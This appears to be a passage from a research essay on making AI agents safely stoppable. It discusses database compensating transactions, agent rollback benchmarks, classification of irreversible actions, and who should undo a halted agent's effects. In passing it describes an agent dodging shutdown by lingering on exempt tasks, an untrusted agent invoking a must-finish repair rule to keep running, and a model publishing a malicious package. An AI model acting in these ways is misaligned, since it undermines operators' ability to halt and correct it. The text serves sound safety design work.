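A message can still have effects after somebody has read it. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site on connecting business software, gives the example of a letter that a company has put in a mailbox. The letter will arrive, but the company can phone the customer and ask her to ignore it. This helps only if somebody is there to make the call and she hasn't already acted on the letter.

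The agent therefore has to take precautions before it sends the message advising the owner's friend to turn down a job. It could hold the message for a day and send it only after checking again. But if the mail program sends the message automatically at the end of the day, halting the agent won't prevent that. The agent could also ask the friend to ignore the advice unless the owner confirms it. If the agent halts and the owner never confirms, the friend can decide as she would have without the message. If no precaution brings the predicted effect below B, the agent must not send the message.

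### How databases undo a step

Database engineers have long dealt with work that stops halfway. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. If a transaction fails, the database restores the old values, and to keep this simple it often makes other users wait until the transaction finishes. Making them wait is impractical when a transaction takes a long time.

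Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed dividing a long transaction into a series of shorter ones, so that other users' transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole series finishes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran. A compensating transaction reverses a step's intended effect without restoring the database's earlier state. For example, reversing a mistaken bank transfer leaves two transfers on the statement.

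Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, explain why restoring the earlier state can be impractical. If other transactions have already used the changed data, the database would have to undo those too, and then any that relied on them. Compensation leaves these other transactions in place. To judge the result, Korth and colleagues compare it with a hypothetical run that includes the other transactions but not the compensated one, much as an impact measure compares the world with one in which the agent didn't act. They call the compensation sound if both runs end in the same state.

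Korth and colleagues give the example of a flight with 100 seats, 95 of them reserved, on which the airline has already rejected ten requests. A customer reserves the last five seats. The airline then refuses another customer who asks for three, and the first customer cancels. The flight ends up with 95 reservations and 11 rejections. Without the first customer, it would have had 98 reservations and ten rejections. The compensation isn't sound, but Korth and colleagues consider it acceptable.

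They also prove that compensation is sound if its operations and those of the other transactions give the same result in either order. Additions and subtractions meet this condition, so a £60 refund can be a full repair as long as nobody made a decision based on the lower balance. The refused customer and the friend who turned down a job both lost something because of the order of events.

Compensation can also go wrong. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends designing each step so that it can be repeated without harm if the first attempt fails. The *saga pattern* entry in arc42's online guide to software quality warns that a charge that seemed to have failed, but was only slow, may go through after its own refund. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* (Colombo and Pace, 2013) found that researchers still had no accepted standard theory of compensation 26 years after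 *Sagas*.

### Undo for language-model agents

Agents built on language models often choose their steps as they go, so it is hard for a programmer to write a compensating action for each one in advance. In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) had a language model plan the whole task, with a compensating action for each step. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

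*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) leaves most of the recovery to an ordinary program that records every tool the agent uses. If a tool fails, the program retries it and then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it goes backwards through the record and reverses each completed step, for example by cancelling a flight the agent booked. Developers can specify which tool reverses which, but otherwise a language model has to work it out.

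Perera and colleagues' "Grand Rollback" test resembles an order to stop halfway. An agent books flights for three people one at a time, but the third booking always fails, so it has to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs. SagaLLM, whose published code the researchers had to repair before it would run, succeeded in one. Ordinary agents failed every time, even when given instructions on how to recover. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every method failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, but the results don't suggest that a stronger model alone solves the problem.

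A clean-up can also go far beyond what is needed without any bad intent. Perera and colleagues ran SagaLLM without its usual limits on a scheduling task that permanent machine breakdowns had made impossible. It replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before abandoning the task.

To undo an action, someone first has to know whether it happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running each task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. In the main experiment, the fault was a lost confirmation. A payment goes through, for example, but the connection drops before the agent receives the receipt.

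Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the cases where they had completed the normal run. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an effect, such as a charge, in 53.3% of trials. Keeping a log on the agent's side raised the recovery rate only from 42.8% to 43.9%, because the log couldn't show whether the remote server had made the change.

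Some servers can recognise a repeated request by a key attached to it. The agents recovered every time on tasks with such a server, but only three of the 12 tasks had one. Sah and colleagues also found a gap between normal performance and recovery in newer commercial models. If somebody halts an agent just after it loses a confirmation, they can't tell from its log whether there is a payment to cancel.

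Most agent research doesn't deal with undoing actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some kind of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer dealt with undoing effects on the outside world.

### Which actions count as irreversible?

Several recent designs sort actions by whether anyone can undo them. *Task-State Governance* (2026) does this for agents that operate graphical interfaces, and *L3M* (2026) for agents that write some of their own tools. Their examples can be compared with those of Korth and colleagues:

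| Source | Possible to undo or compensate | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Korth and colleagues | Reserving a seat, selling goods | Dispensing money, firing a missile |
| *Task-State Governance* | Clearing a draft, sending a mistaken notification | Deleting account archives, completing a financial settlement |
| *L3M* | Changing a file | Sending code to a shared repository, fetching a web page |

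Even fetching a web page sends a request to somebody else's server. The agent can't undo such actions, so *L3M* limits which servers the agent can contact.

Sources treat sent messages differently. *Task-State Governance* says that a cancellation message can compensate for a mistaken notification, while arc42 lists an email as something nobody can retract. A correction may still be good enough. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also calls an action irreversible if compensating for it would cost too much. Someone therefore has to judge whether a correction is good enough and whether it would cost too much.

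RAC makes a riskier choice. If it can't find a way to reverse a tool's action, it assumes the tool had no side effects. Perera and colleagues explain that raising an error in every such case would interfere with harmless actions, such as printing text. But the assumption treats sending an email like searching a database. An agent that has to satisfy the constraint at every halting time needs to do the opposite and treat an unfamiliar action as irreversible until somebody has classified it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions in advance and requiring explicit permission for those that have no compensating action.

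A designer can also delay outside effects. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) describes several agents that edit a program together and release the change to the outside world only after the combined program has passed its tests. If somebody stops the agents before then, people can throw away the unfinished files.

### Who should do the winding down?

An agent is often best placed to clean up after itself, because it may know why it took each step and which steps depend on others, and it can act quickly enough to lift a vase off a moving belt. If people stop it for an ordinary reason, such as a change of plan, it makes sense to let it run a short abort routine.

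But people may also stop an agent because they no longer trust it. Each repair is then a new action by the system they want to stop, and an agent that can cancel payments can probably also make them. Korth and colleagues say that a compensating transaction must finish once it has begun, and this rule would give such an agent an excuse to keep running. The agent may also be bad at repairs, as the ordinary agents were in the Grand Rollback test.

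Operators can cut off the agent first and then decide what to undo. To do this, they need a record of what the agent started and how to cancel each item, as well as the access to cancel it. The agent shouldn't keep this record itself. Mraz and colleagues argue that the program coordinating the agents should record what they read and change, regardless of how the language models behave.

The record must also survive if the agent crashes. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) observes that undo systems for agents usually keep their records inside the software that wrote them. It also reports that one agent framework running everything in a single process lost every session affected by a deliberate fault.

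But operators are slower and may misunderstand what they find. If several agents have been working on the same data, undoing one agent's changes may disrupt the others' work. Even a complete record of requests doesn't show which ones succeeded, so operators may have to check with the bank or whoever else received them.

A separate program could also do the undoing. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called STRATUS, in which an "undo agent" keeps a list of the actions taken and reverses them if necessary. *POLAR* objects that with systems of this kind, people can check the rollback only after the agent has acted. They could catch mistakes more easily if they saw the recovery steps beforehand.

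It is probably best for an agent that people may stop trusting to propose an abort routine before it starts work. People should review the routine, since the agent could propose a bad one, and store it outside the agent, where an operator or a simple program can run it later. Effects that lapse by themselves, like the weekly payment, are better still because nobody has to act to end them.

### What the constraint costs

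Some tasks cannot be stopped safely partway through. If a surgical robot halts halfway through an operation, the patient may be far worse off than if the operation had never begun. The constraint therefore rules out the operation unless a surgeon is ready to take over. Designers could exempt the operation, but then the shutdown button would not work for hours. An agent could also avoid shutdown by spending as much time as possible on exempt tasks.

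Expiry can also do harm. If the £10 a day pays for the owner's medication, the supply stops soon after the agent halts. In the baseline world the owner would have bought the medication himself, so the lapse counts as a deviation. To stay within the bound, the agent would have to arrange a warning that would still reach the owner after it had halted.

The constraint also depends on the agent's predictions. A nanomachine with a copying error might ignore the abort instruction. The model that published a malicious package on PyPI could not have prepared a specific remedy for a security company it didn't know existed. A developer listing ways to offset a retired model's effects would probably not have thought to include a preference for owls hidden in number sequences. An abort routine covers only effects that somebody has foreseen, but limiting how many machines an agent can build or which servers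 it can contact may also help with unforeseen ones.

The designer must also choose B. If B is zero, the agent can do almost nothing. The constraint still applies after the agent has finished, so B must be large enough to permit the result people asked for, unless the deviation measure leaves that result out. If B is large enough to permit a pink car, it also permits any other change that the measure counts as equally large. The designer must also decide whether several tasks share one bound. With a separate limit of £100 for each task, an agent with fifty tasks could cost its owner £5,000 without breaking the rule.
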